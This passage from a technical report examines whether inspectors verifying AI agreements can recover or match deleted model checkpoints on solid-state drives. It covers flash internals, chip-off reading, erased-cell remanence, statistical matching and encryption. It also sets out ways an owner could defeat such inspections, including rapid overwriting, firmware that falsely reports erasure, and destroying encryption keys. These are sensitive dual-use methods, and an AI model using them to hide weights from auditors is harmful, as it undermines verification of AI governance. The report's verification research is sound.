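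But an owner who overwrites the checkpoints before deleting them can finish much faster, because the file system still records where they are. A 14 TB checkpoint spread evenly over a thousand drives takes up 14 GB on each, which a drive can overwrite in less than a minute. Overwriting ninety such checkpoints, about as many as the K2 Team would have kept under its schedule, would take 78 minutes. This works only if the file system writes new data in the same place as the old, and some are designed not to. If staff have already deleted the files normally, they no longer have a list of locations and have to overwrite all the free space. A surprise inspection is therefore most likely to find readable data at a site where staff deleted checkpoints routinely and only later had a reason to hide them.

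## Tests of deletion on complete solid-state drives

Overwritten data can stay on a solid-state drive's flash chips for a time, and inspectors who remove the chips may be able to read it. The amount they can recover depends largely on the drive's firmware, which manufacturers keep secret. The best evidence therefore comes from researchers who deleted data on complete drives and then took the drives apart.

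### The life of a checkpoint page

Suppose a training run saves a checkpoint to a flash drive, and the computer sends the drive one 16 KB page of it to store at address 500. The drive's firmware, the flash translation layer, picks an empty physical page, writes the weights there and records the location in its map. It chooses the page partly to spread writes over all the blocks so that none wears out early, which is called wear levelling. Flash that stores two bits per cell tolerates up to 3,000 erasures, and flash that stores three tolerates only about 1,000 (Kim, Park and colleagues, *Evanesco*, 2020).

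Later, the run saves a newer checkpoint over the old file. The firmware writes the new page elsewhere, points address 500 to it and marks the old page as stale. If staff delete the file instead, the operating system may send a TRIM command for address 500, which also causes the drive to mark the page as stale. Without TRIM, the drive has no record of the deletion and treats the page as live data until the computer writes something else to address 500.

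A stale page keeps its charge until the drive erases the whole block containing it. The drive does this during garbage collection, which starts when empty pages run low. The firmware picks a block, usually one with many stale pages, copies any live pages to another block and erases the original. The drive's hidden capacity, known as overprovisioning, leaves room for this copying. The erase resets every cell in the block, although laboratory work has found faint traces afterwards.

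Firmware tends to put off garbage collection because copying live pages slows the drive and erasing blocks wears it out, as Buddhanoy (2026) explains in the doctoral dissertation *Security Vulnerabilities in 3D NAND Flash Memory*. Blocks have also grown with each generation of 3D flash, which stacks its cells in layers, so each collection has more pages to copy.

A drive's spare area and write rate give a rough estimate of how long a stale page lasts. Suppose a drive has 7 percent spare area, the cluster writes the drive's full capacity once a day, and wear is perfectly even. New writes then use up an amount of flash equal to the spare area in 7 percent of a day, or about 1.7 hours, so a stale page would be gone within a few hours.

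Real drives are less regular. Kim and colleagues tracked stale pages on an emulated 16 GiB drive under three kinds of use. In the database test, repeatedly changed files had at least one stale page for an average of 3.5 full drive writes, or 3.5 days at the rate above. A single page may not have lasted that long, because every change produced new stale pages. Garbage collection also left stale copies of files whose contents never changed, in one case for a total of 2.6 full drive writes.

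Deleted checkpoints probably disappear faster than deleted database records. They are large and the cluster writes each one in one go, so they tend to fill whole blocks. Deleting a checkpoint with TRIM makes those blocks entirely stale, and the drive can erase them without copying anything. Once the run ends and writing stops, though, the drive has less need for empty blocks, so stale pages from the last checkpoints could stay on the chips until the drive cleans up while idle or someone writes to it again.

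### Opening the drives

Wei and colleagues tested 12 drives, three of them USB devices, in the founding study in 2011. They wrote recognizable patterns, called fingerprints, across each drive several times to fill as much of the hidden capacity as possible. Each 512-byte sector held five copies of an 88-byte fingerprint with its own sequence number and checksum. The team then tried to erase the drive, took it apart and read the chips with a device that cost $1,000 to build. They estimated that a simpler version would cost as little as $200.

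The drives contained 6 to 25 percent more flash than their advertised capacity. In a separate test, the team created 1,000 small files on a drive and found up to 16 stale copies of some of them on its chips.

Eight of the 12 drives reported supporting a built-in erase command. One of these encrypted its data, so the team couldn't tell whether the command had worked. Four of the other seven erased reliably. Two had a bug that stopped the command from working unless the firmware had recently restarted. Without a restart, they cleared only the first address but reported the failure. The last drive reported success with all its data intact, and a computer could still open its file system. The count of four is a little uncertain because the paper says elsewhere that three of those drives also encrypt data, and it doesn't explain how the team checked them.

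Overwriting the whole drive twice was enough to erase the old data in most tests, despite the drives' hidden capacity. However, one drive still held about 1 GB, or 1 percent, of the old data after 20 passes. On another drive, a single fingerprint survived a commercial program that overwrites the drive four times.

The team filled 1 GB files with fingerprints and tested 13 published methods of overwriting individual files, none of which removed the data in every test. On the solid-state drives, between 0.01 and 75.7 percent of a file remained, depending on the method and the run, compared with 4.3 to 91.3 percent after ordinary deletion. Gutmann's 35-pass method left at most 4.3 percent on these drives, possibly because so much writing forced the drive to recycle more blocks, but it left 71.7 percent on a USB device. In a test of overwriting free space, 100 passes left at least 79 percent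 of the deleted data on the solid-state drive.

If deletion left 0.01 percent of a 14 TB checkpoint on the drive, 1.4 GB would remain. Inspectors could not recover the full checkpoint from that much data, but it would be far more than they need for matching.

These drives are now at least 15 years old. They connected through SATA or USB, and their chips had a single layer of cells. None supported the block erase command that the industry was then adding to its standards, and the team did not test TRIM.

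### What TRIM does to the evidence

In *Empirical analysis of solid state disk data retention*, King and Vidas (2011) tested TRIM through the normal drive interface. They used 15 solid-state drives, six of which supported TRIM. They stored a 650 MB file and a 900 KB file on each drive, deleted both and read the addresses where the files had been.

Under Windows 7, which sends TRIM commands, King and Vidas recovered none of the large deleted file from any of the six drives, and about a quarter of the small one from three of them. Under Windows XP, which does not send TRIM, they recovered all of the large file from the same six drives. They also wrote a short script that trimmed a whole drive in about 20 seconds, and found no data on the drive afterward.

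The drives were read only through the normal interface, so these results don't show that the chips were blank. According to Rossmann Group, a data recovery company, many drives return zeros for a trimmed address immediately, before they erase the cells. The 20-second script may have emptied the drive's map while leaving much of the data in place. Rossmann Group also says that the equivalent commands on NVMe and SCSI drives start the same process.

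TRIM can shorten or lengthen the time that deleted data stays on the flash chips. It lets the drive skip copying the deleted pages, so blocks are ready to erase sooner. But it can also leave the drive with so many stale blocks that some are not erased for a long time. Which effect is larger depends on the firmware and on how heavily the cluster uses the drive.

*SSD Forensic* (Hadi, Khan and Harris, 2023), a study of three SATA drives, also reviews earlier experiments that show how timing affects recovery. In one, the Linux file system ext4 sent TRIM commands in batches, so a recently deleted file could still be readable. In another, researchers formatted a drive and cut the power at once. The drive started garbage collection as soon as the power came back, and within minutes the data was unrecoverable. A write blocker, which stops the investigator's computer from changing a drive, did not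 prevent this because the drive's own firmware was erasing the data. Inspectors who want to recover stale pages should therefore keep a drive unpowered until they have removed its chips.

Examiners may not need to remove the chips if TRIM is off. In *Static Forensic Analysis of File Carving on SSDs*, Dahlan, Yudhana and Yuliansyah (2026) used free software to recover 81 of 88 files from formatted consumer drives, and TRIM was off on the external drive they tested. The paper gives several different success rates, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the result fits those of King and Vidas.

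Hadi and colleagues say that TRIM does not work over USB, in network storage or in RAID, where several drives act as one. That may not always be true in a data centre, since Rossmann Group describes a version of TRIM for enterprise storage networks. Inspectors would have to check the particular cluster's settings and whether the software between the file system and the drives passes the command on.

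### Newer drives

None of these studies read the chips of an NVMe drive, the fast type that data centres now commonly use. Some of the findings should still apply, because NVMe drives also write new data to empty pages and erase it in blocks. Their spare area is much larger in absolute terms. A 30 TB drive with 7 percent spare area has 2.1 TB that ordinary commands can't address, about the size of the 16-bit weights of a trillion-parameter model. Inspectors are unlikely to find a whole model there, though, because the spare area holds a mixture of stale data from everything the drive has recently stored.

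Owners also have better erase commands than in 2011. In the online forum thread *List of NVMe Drives' Format/Sanitize Support*, a user posted output from a 4 TB Samsung consumer drive that reports support for both block erase and cryptographic erase. This does not prove that the commands work, because a drive can report success falsely, as one did in 2011.

Most later testing of erase commands seems to take place in private. A presentation at the Flash Memory Summit (2018), an industry conference, names two recovery companies that do such tests. The manufacturer submits several drives with the same firmware, and the testers write known data across them, run the erase command and check what the drives return. Micron hired one of these companies, Kroll Ontrack, to confirm that the sanitize function on its model 1100, a consumer SATA drive, removes all user data. This account comes from the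 manufacturer that paid for the test and covers only one model, so it is weak evidence about drives from other companies.

The same presentation warns that tools from the US National Security Agency included altered firmware that made drives report a successful erase without erasing anything. In most inspections, the owner wants the data erased. But if an agreement required a site to delete a model while inspectors watched, the owner could use such firmware to keep the model.

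After some erase commands, a drive will not return any data because the stored error-correcting codes no longer match. SNIA (2024), a storage industry association, describes a newer feature of the NVMe standard that lets a computer read the flash anyway, right after a successful erase. Inspectors could use it to check an erase they had witnessed. Unless they read the chips directly, though, they would still be relying on the drive's firmware to return what is actually stored there.

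### Reading the chips directly

In chip-off reading, technicians first remove the flash chips from the circuit board. A case presented at the Flash Memory Summit (2019) involved a 256 GB memory card that its owner had reformatted by mistake. Nothing was recoverable through the normal interface, so technicians detached the flash with an infrared heater, cleaned it and read it directly. A chip reader copies every page, including a few extra bytes where the controller keeps its own records, which produces a raw copy with live and stale pages mixed together.

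Flash cells often produce wrong bits even in normal use, so the controller stores an error-correcting code with each page. Inspectors have to identify the code before they can use it to repair the data. If they can't identify it, they may still be able to match a page to a known model despite the errors.

Next they have to undo the scrambling. Drives scramble data because long runs of identical bits cause errors in neighbouring cells. A scrambler combines the data with a seemingly random sequence of bits, the scrambling key, using an operation called XOR. This flips the data bits where the key has a one, so applying the same key again restores the original. The scrambler can be in the controller or the flash chip, and manufacturers publish neither the method nor the keys.

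In *Descrambling the Scrambler*, Buddhanoy, Rahman and colleagues describe how they extracted keys from ordinary flash chips in 2026. They wrote a known pattern D to an empty page, and the chip stored D XOR K, where K is the key. They then wrote the exact opposite of D to the same page without erasing it. The chip applied the same key, so the new scrambled data was the opposite of what was already stored. Writing can only turn ones into zeros, and every bit was zero in one of the two versions, so the whole page ended up as zeros. When they read the page, the chip applied the key to those zeros and returned K.

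Buddhanoy's dissertation reports that, on a 3D chip with 16 KB pages, the key for each page consisted of 32 sequences of 16 bytes, each repeated 32 times. The keys differed between pages in a block but were the same in every block and in every chip with the same part number. An inspector could therefore extract them from a newly bought chip without touching the evidence. The tests covered six part numbers, all from Micron. Only one was a 3D chip, and it had 32 layers, far fewer than current chips have.

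These keys also have limited forensic value. Before the second write, the chip returned the known pattern without errors, which means it was unscrambling data on every read. Inspectors who read such a chip through its pins would get unscrambled data without knowing the key. They would need a key if the controller had scrambled the data, but this method doesn't extract controller keys. They might get those by filling an identical drive with known data and reading its chips, provided the drive doesn't encrypt what it stores. If it does, unscrambling gives only encrypted data.

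Finally, inspectors have to put the pieces in order. Wei and colleagues found that some drives interleave data, such as by putting odd-numbered bytes on one chip and even-numbered bytes on another. For a model stored in the BF16 format, this could put all the bytes with a recognizable pattern on one chip and the random-looking ones on the other, and a search of the second chip alone would then miss the model.

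The controller's records can help inspectors sort the pages. In the firmware design that Wei and colleagues used for their simulations, the drive stores each page's address in the page's extra bytes so that it can rebuild its map after a restart. Inspectors could use these addresses to line up neighbouring pages and find several versions of the same page. Reassembly would be much harder in an inspection than it was with the 2011 fingerprints, because each fingerprint carried a label and a checksum, which weights lack.

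### Duplicate copies and layout traces

A drive's firmware can leave copies of data that the user did not make. *Duplicates also Matter!* (Chen and Chen, 2022) traces them to three firmware functions. Garbage collection copies live pages out of a block but typically does not erase the block until the drive is idle. Wear levelling does the same when it moves rarely changed data onto a more worn block. When a block becomes unreliable, the drive copies the data elsewhere and stops using the block, usually without erasing it.

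Chen and Chen simulated a 128 GB drive using recorded activity from financial systems and a search engine. They found between 2.18 and 2.44 GB of duplicates, or about 1.7 to 1.9 percent of the drive's capacity. A training cluster writes in a different pattern, so the share of duplicates on its drives could be higher or lower.

Retired blocks may be the most durable of these sources, because the drive no longer writes to them. A block of 576 pages of 16 KB each holds about 4.7 million 16-bit weights. Ordinary overwriting can't reach it, even with repeated passes. An erase command might clear it if the firmware includes retired blocks and they still respond. But as with retired sectors on a hard drive, the block may be too old or too damaged to help.

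Even after data is gone, a drive can also show that it once existed. In *Sanitizing Data is Not Enough!*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2016) call such signs structural artifacts and argue that they can appear at every level of a computer system. Suppose a drive fills its blocks in the order that data arrives, and a long gap separates two pages of a log file. The gap suggests that the computer wrote other data in between and later deleted it. Inspectors might be able to estimate the amount of deleted data and roughly when the computer wrote it.

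Deletion is routine on a training cluster, so such a gap would mainly help contradict an owner's claim that a drive had never held large files. Chen, Jia and colleagues also designed firmware, called TedFlash, that removes these traces, so that after a deletion the layout looks as if the data had never been there.

### Locking pages instead of erasing them

A drive could avoid most of these leftovers by destroying each page as soon as it becomes stale. Erasing the whole block every time would be slow, so researchers have tried overwriting the stale page in place. This can damage live data, because flash with several bits per cell stores bits from different pages in the same cells. When Kim and colleagues overwrote one of the two pages sharing a row of cells, 7.4 percent of the partner pages became unreadable. On chips with three bits per cell, overwriting two of the three pages made the third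 unreadable in every case.

Evanesco is a proposed technique that locks stale pages but leaves their data in the cells. Each page has a small flag stored in spare cells on the chip. When a file is deleted, the drive sets the flags for its pages, and the chip then returns only zeros when those pages are read. There is no unlock command. The flag resets only when the drive erases the block, which also destroys the data. A second command locks a whole block at once.

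Kim and colleagues tested the locks on 160 3D flash chips and found no harm to neighbouring data. On an emulated drive, locking allowed an average of 2.9 times as many operations per second as overwriting pages in place, and required 62 percent fewer block erasures.

Evanesco would defeat ordinary chip-off reading because the lock is inside the chip being read. Kim and colleagues designed it to resist an attacker who can remove the chips, send them any known command and obtain the owner's encryption keys. The remaining option would be to examine the cells with an electron microscope, and they knew of no one who had done this with modern 3D flash.

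The locks could still leave evidence of deletion. An erased page normally reads as all ones at the chip, while a locked page reads as all zeros. Until the drive erased the blocks containing the locked pages, an inspector could count those pages and estimate how much data the owner had recently deleted.

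## Laboratory recovery from erased flash cells

A block erase makes every cell in the block read as blank, but physical differences between the cells remain. Researchers have used these differences to infer what the cells used to hold, getting about 60 to 80 percent of the bits right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This error rate is too high to rebuild a model, but the recovered bits may be enough to match a page to a model that inspectors already have.

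### Threshold voltage

A flash cell's threshold voltage is the voltage at which it starts to conduct. Electrons stored in the cell raise it. To read a cell that stores one bit, the chip applies a reference voltage between the two expected threshold levels. An erased cell has a low threshold, so it conducts and reads as one. A programmed cell, to which the chip has added electrons, doesn't conduct and reads as zero. Chips that store two, three or four bits per cell divide about the same voltage range into four, eight or sixteen levels.

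An ordinary read shows only whether a cell's threshold voltage is above or below a reference voltage. *Investigation of Data Deletion Vulnerabilities in NAND Flash Memory Based Storage* (2020) points out that a chip can therefore report a successful erase while some electrons remain in the cell. Two cells with the same threshold voltage may also lose charge at different rates because of what they held before.

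Many chips accept a command that shifts the reference voltage. An examiner can repeat a read at many voltages to estimate each cell's threshold without cutting the chip open.

### Pages overwritten with zeros

In scrubbing, a drive deletes a stale page by programming all its cells to zero. *Data Recovery from “Scrubbed” NAND Flash Storage* (Hasan and Ray, 2020) showed that the old data can remain recoverable.

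When a chip scrubs an old page by setting every cell to zero, it adds electrons only to the cells that held ones. The original zeros have been slowly leaking charge since the chip wrote them, so their threshold voltages are slightly lower than those of the new zeros. Hasan and Ray separated the two groups by starting a block erase and interrupting it with a reset command. The partial erase lowered all the thresholds, and the old zeros turned into ones first, which produced an inverted copy of the original data.

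They tested this with a black-and-white picture of Einstein on a Toshiba chip that stores one bit per cell. They baked the chip for three hours at 120°C to imitate long storage, scrubbed the pages, and interrupted the erase with a reset. With the best timing, 77.5 percent of the bits were correct. A Micron chip gave only 53.7 percent, which is close to chance. On two other chips, the erase finished before the reset took effect, so they recovered nothing, though faster electronics might have worked.

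Few inspectors are likely to find pages in this condition, because only a drive with special firmware would scrub them. Hasan and Ray also thought a block erase came closer to removing the physical traces, because it takes the electrons out of the cells. Ray later supervised the dissertation that tested this.

### Blocks that the chip has erased

In *Data Remanence in Flash Memory Devices* (2005), Skorobogatov could still detect leftover charge in a small microcontroller's flash memory after 100 erase cycles. The cells' threshold voltages differed from one another by more than a single erase changed them, so he had to compare each cell's threshold before and after a further erase. When he programmed every cell to zero before erasing, he could no longer tell what the cells had previously held.

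Buddhanoy tested modern 3D flash chips in 2026. The experiments followed six steps:

1. Write a picture to a 16 KB page and fill the rest of the block with random data.
2. Bake the chip, usually at 120°C for 30 or 60 minutes, to imitate months of storage.
3. Erase the block, after which the page reads as all ones.
4. Write zeros to the page, so that every cell has a similar threshold again.
5. Bake the chip a second time, usually for an hour at 120°C or 150°C, so that the cells lose charge.
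6. Read the page at a series of reference voltages and choose the one that best separates the cells.

In an inspection, the site would already have done the first three steps, with actual time in storage replacing the first bake. Inspectors would do the other three on chips they had removed from the drive.

The method works because cells that held a one lose charge faster in the second bake than cells that held a zero. Buddhanoy explains this differently for the two main designs of flash cell. Charge-trap chips store electrons in a layer shared by a whole stack of cells. Erasing a cell adds positive charges to this layer. If the cell then stores a one for a long time, those charges drift towards the gaps between cells, and the next erase leaves them there. When the chip later writes a zero, it has to add extra electrons to reach the same threshold. In the second bake, the positive charges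 cancel some of these electrons and the threshold drops.

Each cell in a floating-gate chip stores electrons in a separate piece of silicon surrounded by an insulating oxide. Repeated writing and erasing breaks chemical bonds in the oxide. Some of the damage repairs itself during storage, but mainly in cells that hold a zero. Cells that held a one stay more damaged and leak electrons faster when the chip next programs them. *Life-after-Death* (Buddhanoy, Pasricha and Ray, 2024), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, supports this explanation. It found that heating restored worn cells much better if they were in the programmed state at the time.

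The table lists Buddhanoy's main results. The wear column shows how many times the chip had written and erased the block before the test.

| Chip | Cell design | Bits per cell | Wear (cycles) | First bake at 120°C | Correct bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 176-layer | Charge-trap | 1 | 1 | 30 minutes | 76.5% |
| 176-layer | Charge-trap | 1 | 30,000 | 30 minutes | 78.0% |
| 64-layer | Charge-trap | 1 | 1 | 30 minutes | 62.4% |
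| 64-layer | Charge-trap | 1 | 30,000 | 30 minutes | 68.6% |
| 64-layer | Floating-gate | 1 | 3,000 | 60 minutes | 70.6% |
| 96-layer | Floating-gate | 1 | 3,000 | 60 minutes | 67.3% |
| 64-layer | Floating-gate | 2 (one page type) | 5,000 | 30 minutes | about 65% |

With a longer first bake, the 176-layer chip reached about 80 percent. The type of data made little difference. Pictures, text and random bits all gave 76 to 78 percent on a charge-trap chip and 63.5 to 65 percent on a floating-gate chip. The result for random bits is the most relevant to recovering models, because much of a model's data looks random and drives scramble what they store.

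In two-bit mode, each row of cells holds two pages, and Buddhanoy reports recovery for only one of them. Accuracy was about 65, 40, 70 and 75 percent for cells that had been at the four levels, from lowest to highest, so the method did worse than guessing for the second level. These figures average 62.5 percent, slightly below the reported overall accuracy.

### Storage time, wear and reuse

The trace grows stronger the longer the data stays in place. On the 176-layer chip, accuracy rose from about 76.5 percent after 30 minutes of baking at 120°C to about 80 percent after 13 hours. Buddhanoy converts baking time into storage time with the Arrhenius equation, a standard formula for how heat speeds up processes, and treats 30 minutes at 120°C as about nine months at 25°C. By the same formula, 13 hours represents about 18 years, far longer than anyone would keep a checkpoint. But drives in running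 servers are warmer. At 45°C, the two baking times represent about three weeks and about 19 months of storage.

These conversions may be very inaccurate for modern flash. Slides from a 2026 keynote at the CHEOPS storage workshop cite a study in which baking underestimated the errors from real long-term storage by a factor of more than ten. An abstract published by StorageNewsletter, a trade outlet, reports that the standard formula is inaccurate for charge-trap chips with four bits per cell.

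Tests without the first bake avoid this problem. Buddhanoy stored the picture on a nearly new charge-trap block for four days at 25°C and recovered about 70 percent of its bits. A page of all zeros would have matched 54 percent, because that share of the picture's bits were zeros. Faint traces of the picture appeared after about three hours of storage on a charge-trap chip and about one hour on a worn floating-gate chip.

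Wear matters more for floating-gate chips than for charge-trap chips, which had strong traces even on nearly new blocks. The trace in floating-gate chips depends on damage to the oxide, and the picture became visible only on blocks with about 1,000 cycles or more. A cluster that writes a drive's full capacity once a day would take nearly three years to reach that, assuming even wear and no extra writing by the firmware.

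Reusing a block weakens or removes the trace. Buddhanoy erased floating-gate blocks and refilled them with random data before the final erase. Accuracy fell from 65 percent to 61 after one such cycle, 60 after two and 56 after three. On charge-trap chips, the data could be recovered only once, and the trace did not persist through repeated cycles.

Most of a training run's checkpoints would therefore leave little behind, because newer ones soon replace them. The best candidates for recovery are the few checkpoints that a site kept for weeks or months and then erased shortly before an inspection, without using the drive again. These are also the checkpoints that an owner is most likely to want to hide.

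A charge-trap chip allows only one attempt, so the owner's experts could not repeat the test on the same page to check the result. Inspectors would therefore have to save every reading. Writing zeros to a seized chip and heating it also alters the evidence, so the parties to an agreement would have to accept this in advance.

### Too many errors to run a model

If each bit has an 80 percent chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the chance of recovering a 16-bit weight intact is 0.8¹⁶, or about 2.8 percent. At 65 percent per bit, it falls to about 0.1 percent. Even at the higher rate, a fifth of the weights would have the wrong sign, and errors in the exponents would make many others far too large or too small.

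The drive's error-correcting code would not repair this much damage. A bit that is right 80 percent of the time carries at most 0.28 bits of information. At that error rate, even a perfect code would need more than twice as much space as the data it protects, but a drive reserves only a small part of each page for error correction.

Inspectors can't fill the gap by knowing what weights usually look like either. Each of a recovered weight's 16 bits provides only 0.28 bits of information, for a total of at most about 4.5 bits, whereas an exact BF16 weight contains about 10.6 bits of information. Reading the cells at several voltages would help somewhat by showing which bits are more certain, but no published test has measured how much.

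Several copies of the same data would help more. If inspectors had five erased copies of a page, each 80 percent correct with independent errors, a majority vote would get 94 percent of the bits right. About 38 percent of the weights would then have every bit correct. Despite this large improvement, the result would still be unlikely to work as a model. Nobody has tested this kind of vote on erased flash.

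### Matching a noisy page to a known model

Matching can succeed with far more errors because it uses the whole page at once. A 16 KB page holds 131,072 bits. In a page unrelated to the model, about half of them (65,536) would agree with the model by chance. That count would typically vary by about 181 bits, the standard deviation given by √(131,072 × 0.5 × 0.5).

At 65 percent accuracy, about 85,200 bits would agree with the right model, which is roughly 19,660 more than expected by chance, or 109 standard deviations. At 80 percent accuracy, the excess would be 217 standard deviations. Inspectors would have to try about a trillion positions in a trillion-parameter model, and the best chance score among them would be about seven standard deviations above the mean. Under ideal conditions, an accuracy of just over 51 percent would be enough to exceed that score.

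Conditions would not be ideal, and the calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **Errors are independent.** Real errors may cluster, for example because some layers of a chip leak faster than others. If they rose and fell together in groups of 100 bits, the standard deviation would be ten times as large and the 65 percent result would be about 11 standard deviations from chance, which is still enough.
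- **Ones and zeros are balanced.** If the page and the model both contain more zeros than ones, they will agree more often than half the time for that reason alone.
- **The alignment is known.** Each flash cell has a fixed address, so a reading can't gain or lose bits as it can with a microscope image of a hard disk. But inspectors must still work out how the controller divided the data between chips.
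- **The scrambling is known.** Buddhanoy and colleagues extracted keys from some chips, but a controller may add its own scrambling. Undoing it with the right key doesn't increase the number of errors.
- **The data is unencrypted.** Buddhanoy assumes this too. Without the encryption key, the recovered bits would match nothing.

Even when all of these hold, 50 percent is too low a baseline for comparing one model with another. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reports that BF16 models from unrelated families differed in more than 6 of the 16 bits per weight, so they agreed on up to about 62 percent of bits. The extra agreement comes mainly from the exponents, because the same few values are common in most models.

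Suppose inspectors recover a page with 65 percent accuracy and compare it with an unrelated model that shares 62.5 percent of its bits with the true one. A recovered bit agrees with the unrelated model if it is right and the two models share it, or if it is wrong and they differ. The expected agreement is 0.65 × 0.625 + 0.35 × 0.375, or about 53.8 percent. That is 27 standard deviations above 50 percent, so inspectors who used 50 percent as their baseline would wrongly match the page to almost any language model. The true model would score 65 percent, about 81 standard deviations above the unrelated one.

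Inspectors can avoid most of this problem by comparing only the sign and mantissa bits, as they would with an overwritten hard drive. At 65 percent accuracy, the right model's score would still be about 77 standard deviations above chance. They should also run the same comparison on several unrelated models to see how high a false match can score.

Related models are harder to tell apart. Wang and colleagues found that models from the same family differ in about 3.5 to 6 bits per weight. A close relative of the true model could therefore score about 58 percent on a page recovered with 65 percent accuracy. The true model would also score 58 percent if the recovery were only 58 percent accurate, and inspectors would not know the accuracy in advance. They could compare all the candidate models and choose the one with the highest score, but with only one candidate they could not be sure whether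 the site had held that model or a relative.

### What an owner could do about it

Buddhanoy proposes several ways to remove the traces. One is to write zeros to the chip, bake it and then erase it, which reduced recovery substantially on a charge-trap chip. On a worn floating-gate chip, one round with an hour of baking at 120°C lowered recovery accuracy from 65 to 60 percent, and more rounds lowered it further. Baking thousands of drives would be slow and conspicuous.

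Another way to prevent recovery is to fill the block with new data and erase it again. Three rounds with random data left no visible picture on the floating-gate chip. Writing the exact opposite of the old data worked in one or two rounds, but the owner would need a copy of that data. A drive could also prevent traces from forming by periodically moving long-stored data to new blocks and writing zeros over the old ones.

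Overwriting with random data is the practical choice for an owner with some notice. A 30 TB flash drive that writes 3 gigabytes a second takes just under three hours to fill, so three rounds would take between eight and nine hours, and a site could overwrite all its drives at once. But ordinary writes might not reach every block in the hidden capacity.

A picture may still be statistically detectable when it is no longer visible. Buddhanoy judged these methods partly by whether the picture was visible, but about 56 percent of the bits were still correct after three rounds with random data. For one page, that would be 43 standard deviations above chance if the picture had equal numbers of zeros and ones. The picture may have contained up to 54 percent zeros, which would explain most of the excess, but even two percentage points of real signal would be more than 14 standard deviations. Tests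 that use balanced random data and compare the result with the original statistically would show how many rounds an owner needs.

### Does block erase still count as Purge?

NIST counts a drive's block erase command as Purge, the standard meant to prevent recovery even by state-of-the-art laboratories, but Buddhanoy concludes that block erase is not enough for secure deletion. Nobody has recovered anything close to a usable set of weights from erased cells, so an owner who wants to keep the weights secret has less reason to worry than that conclusion suggests. The risk is greater for an owner who wants to deny having held a particular model, because a match between noisy recovered data and the model's weights could be strong evidence.

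The experiments also tested a chip's basic erase command. A drive's sanitize command may do more, such as writing new data afterwards or destroying an encryption key. Buddhanoy did not test complete drives, so the results don't show that a drive with a well-designed sanitize command fails to meet the standard.

All the recoveries from modern storage chips come from Ray's laboratory and its former students, and no outside group appears to have repeated them. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) provide independent evidence that a cell's history affects its later behaviour. In *Impact of Program–Erase Operation Intervals at Different Temperatures*, they found that the time between writing and erasing affects the reliability of three-bit charge-trap cells, but they did not try to recover old data.

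The biggest gap is in cells that store three or four bits each, which large drives commonly use and Buddhanoy leaves to future work. The charge-trap chips in the one-bit tests can also store three bits in the same physical cells, but the levels are then closer together, so a trace would be harder to separate. Buddhanoy expects that one page in each row may still be partly recoverable. Some parts of a dense chip also store fewer bits per cell. In a four-bit chip that Buddhanoy examined for another purpose, several rows at the edges of each block stored only two bits per cell.

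Nobody has tried the method on model weights. Researchers tested it on a few pages at known locations on chips they had prepared themselves, and scored the results against the original data. An inspector would start with an erased drive, not knowing which blocks had held the checkpoint, how long it had been there or what the drive had done with those blocks since. A realistic test would store a checkpoint on a complete drive for several months, run the drive's own erase command, and ask examiners to pick the right model from a list.

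## Encrypted drives and the destruction of keys

The recovery methods described so far work only on unencrypted data. If a drive encrypts what it stores, inspectors who read every cell perfectly still get ciphertext, which looks random to anyone without the key. The owner can make the whole drive unreadable by destroying a 32-byte key.

### How a self-encrypting drive works

A self-encrypting drive's controller encrypts data before writing it and decrypts it when a computer reads it. In *Self-encrypting deception* (2019), Meijer and van Gastel explain that these drives have a dedicated circuit for AES, the standard cipher, so encryption uses none of the computer's processing power. The drive generates a random data key and encrypts everything with it from the first write, even if the owner never sets a password. Without a password, the drive keeps the key in a form it can use by itself and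 decrypts the data for any computer that connects. Inspectors who reach such a drive before anyone locks or erases it can read its files as usual.

When the owner sets a password, a well-designed drive calculates a second key from it and uses that key to encrypt, or wrap, the data key. If the owner changes the password, the drive only has to rewrap the 32-byte data key, instead of re-encrypting 30 TB of data. There can be several layers of wrapping. Opal, a common standard for these drives, lets the owner divide a drive into ranges with separate data keys and erase one range while keeping the rest.

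Cryptographic erase destroys either the data key or a key that wraps it, and leaves the ciphertext in place.

Encryption also protects stale pages on a drive that nobody has erased. Chip-off reading bypasses the controller, so inspectors would have to read these pages through the controller while it still had the key. Meijer and van Gastel did something similar on a Samsung drive by running their own code on the controller to search the raw flash for old key records.

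### Keys outside the drive

Data can also be encrypted on the computer before it reaches the drive, by programs such as BitLocker on Windows and the LUKS2 system on Linux. These programs typically keep the key in main memory while the disk is in use, but they also need a stored copy, usually wrapped with a password. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that such products often store keys in the file system or elsewhere on the drive where software can reach them. On a flash drive, an old copy of the key may survive an overwrite.

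File systems can encrypt individual files or folders, so an owner could destroy the key to one checkpoint without affecting the others. But Meijer and van Gastel point out that full-disk encryption also covers temporary files and caches, which file-level encryption may miss.

In larger systems, a separate server or cloud service often manages the keys. The Trusted Computing Group's *Key Per IO Security Subsystem Class SSC Specification FAQ* describes drives that receive their keys from outside and can use many at once. Only one customer's machine may have a particular key. Chandramouli and Hibbard say that destroying keys may be the only workable way to purge data for cloud storage customers who have no access to the physical drives. Destroying a key also makes backups unreadable if the same key protects them.

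### What destroying a key achieves

Destroying a key takes the same time however much data it protects. In *SAFE*, Swanson and Wei (2011) timed the built-in erase commands of several solid-state drives. The one that encrypted its data finished in 0.7 to 0.8 seconds, while successful erases on four other drives took between 7.5 and 59 seconds. SNIA gives a typical time of a few seconds. A site could send the command to a thousand drives at once, so even a surprise inspection might come too late.

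Guessing the key would take far too long. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷. If a billion machines each tried a trillion keys a second, they would need about 1.8 × 10⁴⁸ years to try half of them. For a 128-bit key, which Opal also allows, they would need about 5 billion years. A quantum computer running Grover's search algorithm could in theory find a 256-bit key in about 2¹²⁸ steps, but at a billion steps a second this would take about 10²² years.

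These figures assume that AES has no serious weakness. Swanson and Wei give possible future attacks on the cipher as one reason to erase the flash as well as the key. The key must also be random. If it contained only 40 bits of randomness, a single machine trying a billion keys a second would find it in about 18 minutes at most.

Without the key, inspectors can't recover the weights from the ciphertext or match it to a known model. Even with an exact copy of the model, they can't predict its encrypted pages, because those depend on the key. Disk encryption also commonly uses XTS, a mode that encrypts 16 bytes at a time and mixes in the data's address. The same page of weights therefore produces different ciphertext at each address, and a list of hashes would not match any of it.

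The ciphertext can still show how much data a drive held. On flash, inspectors could count the pages that are not blank, but not tell whether those pages held model weights or training text.

### NIST's conditions

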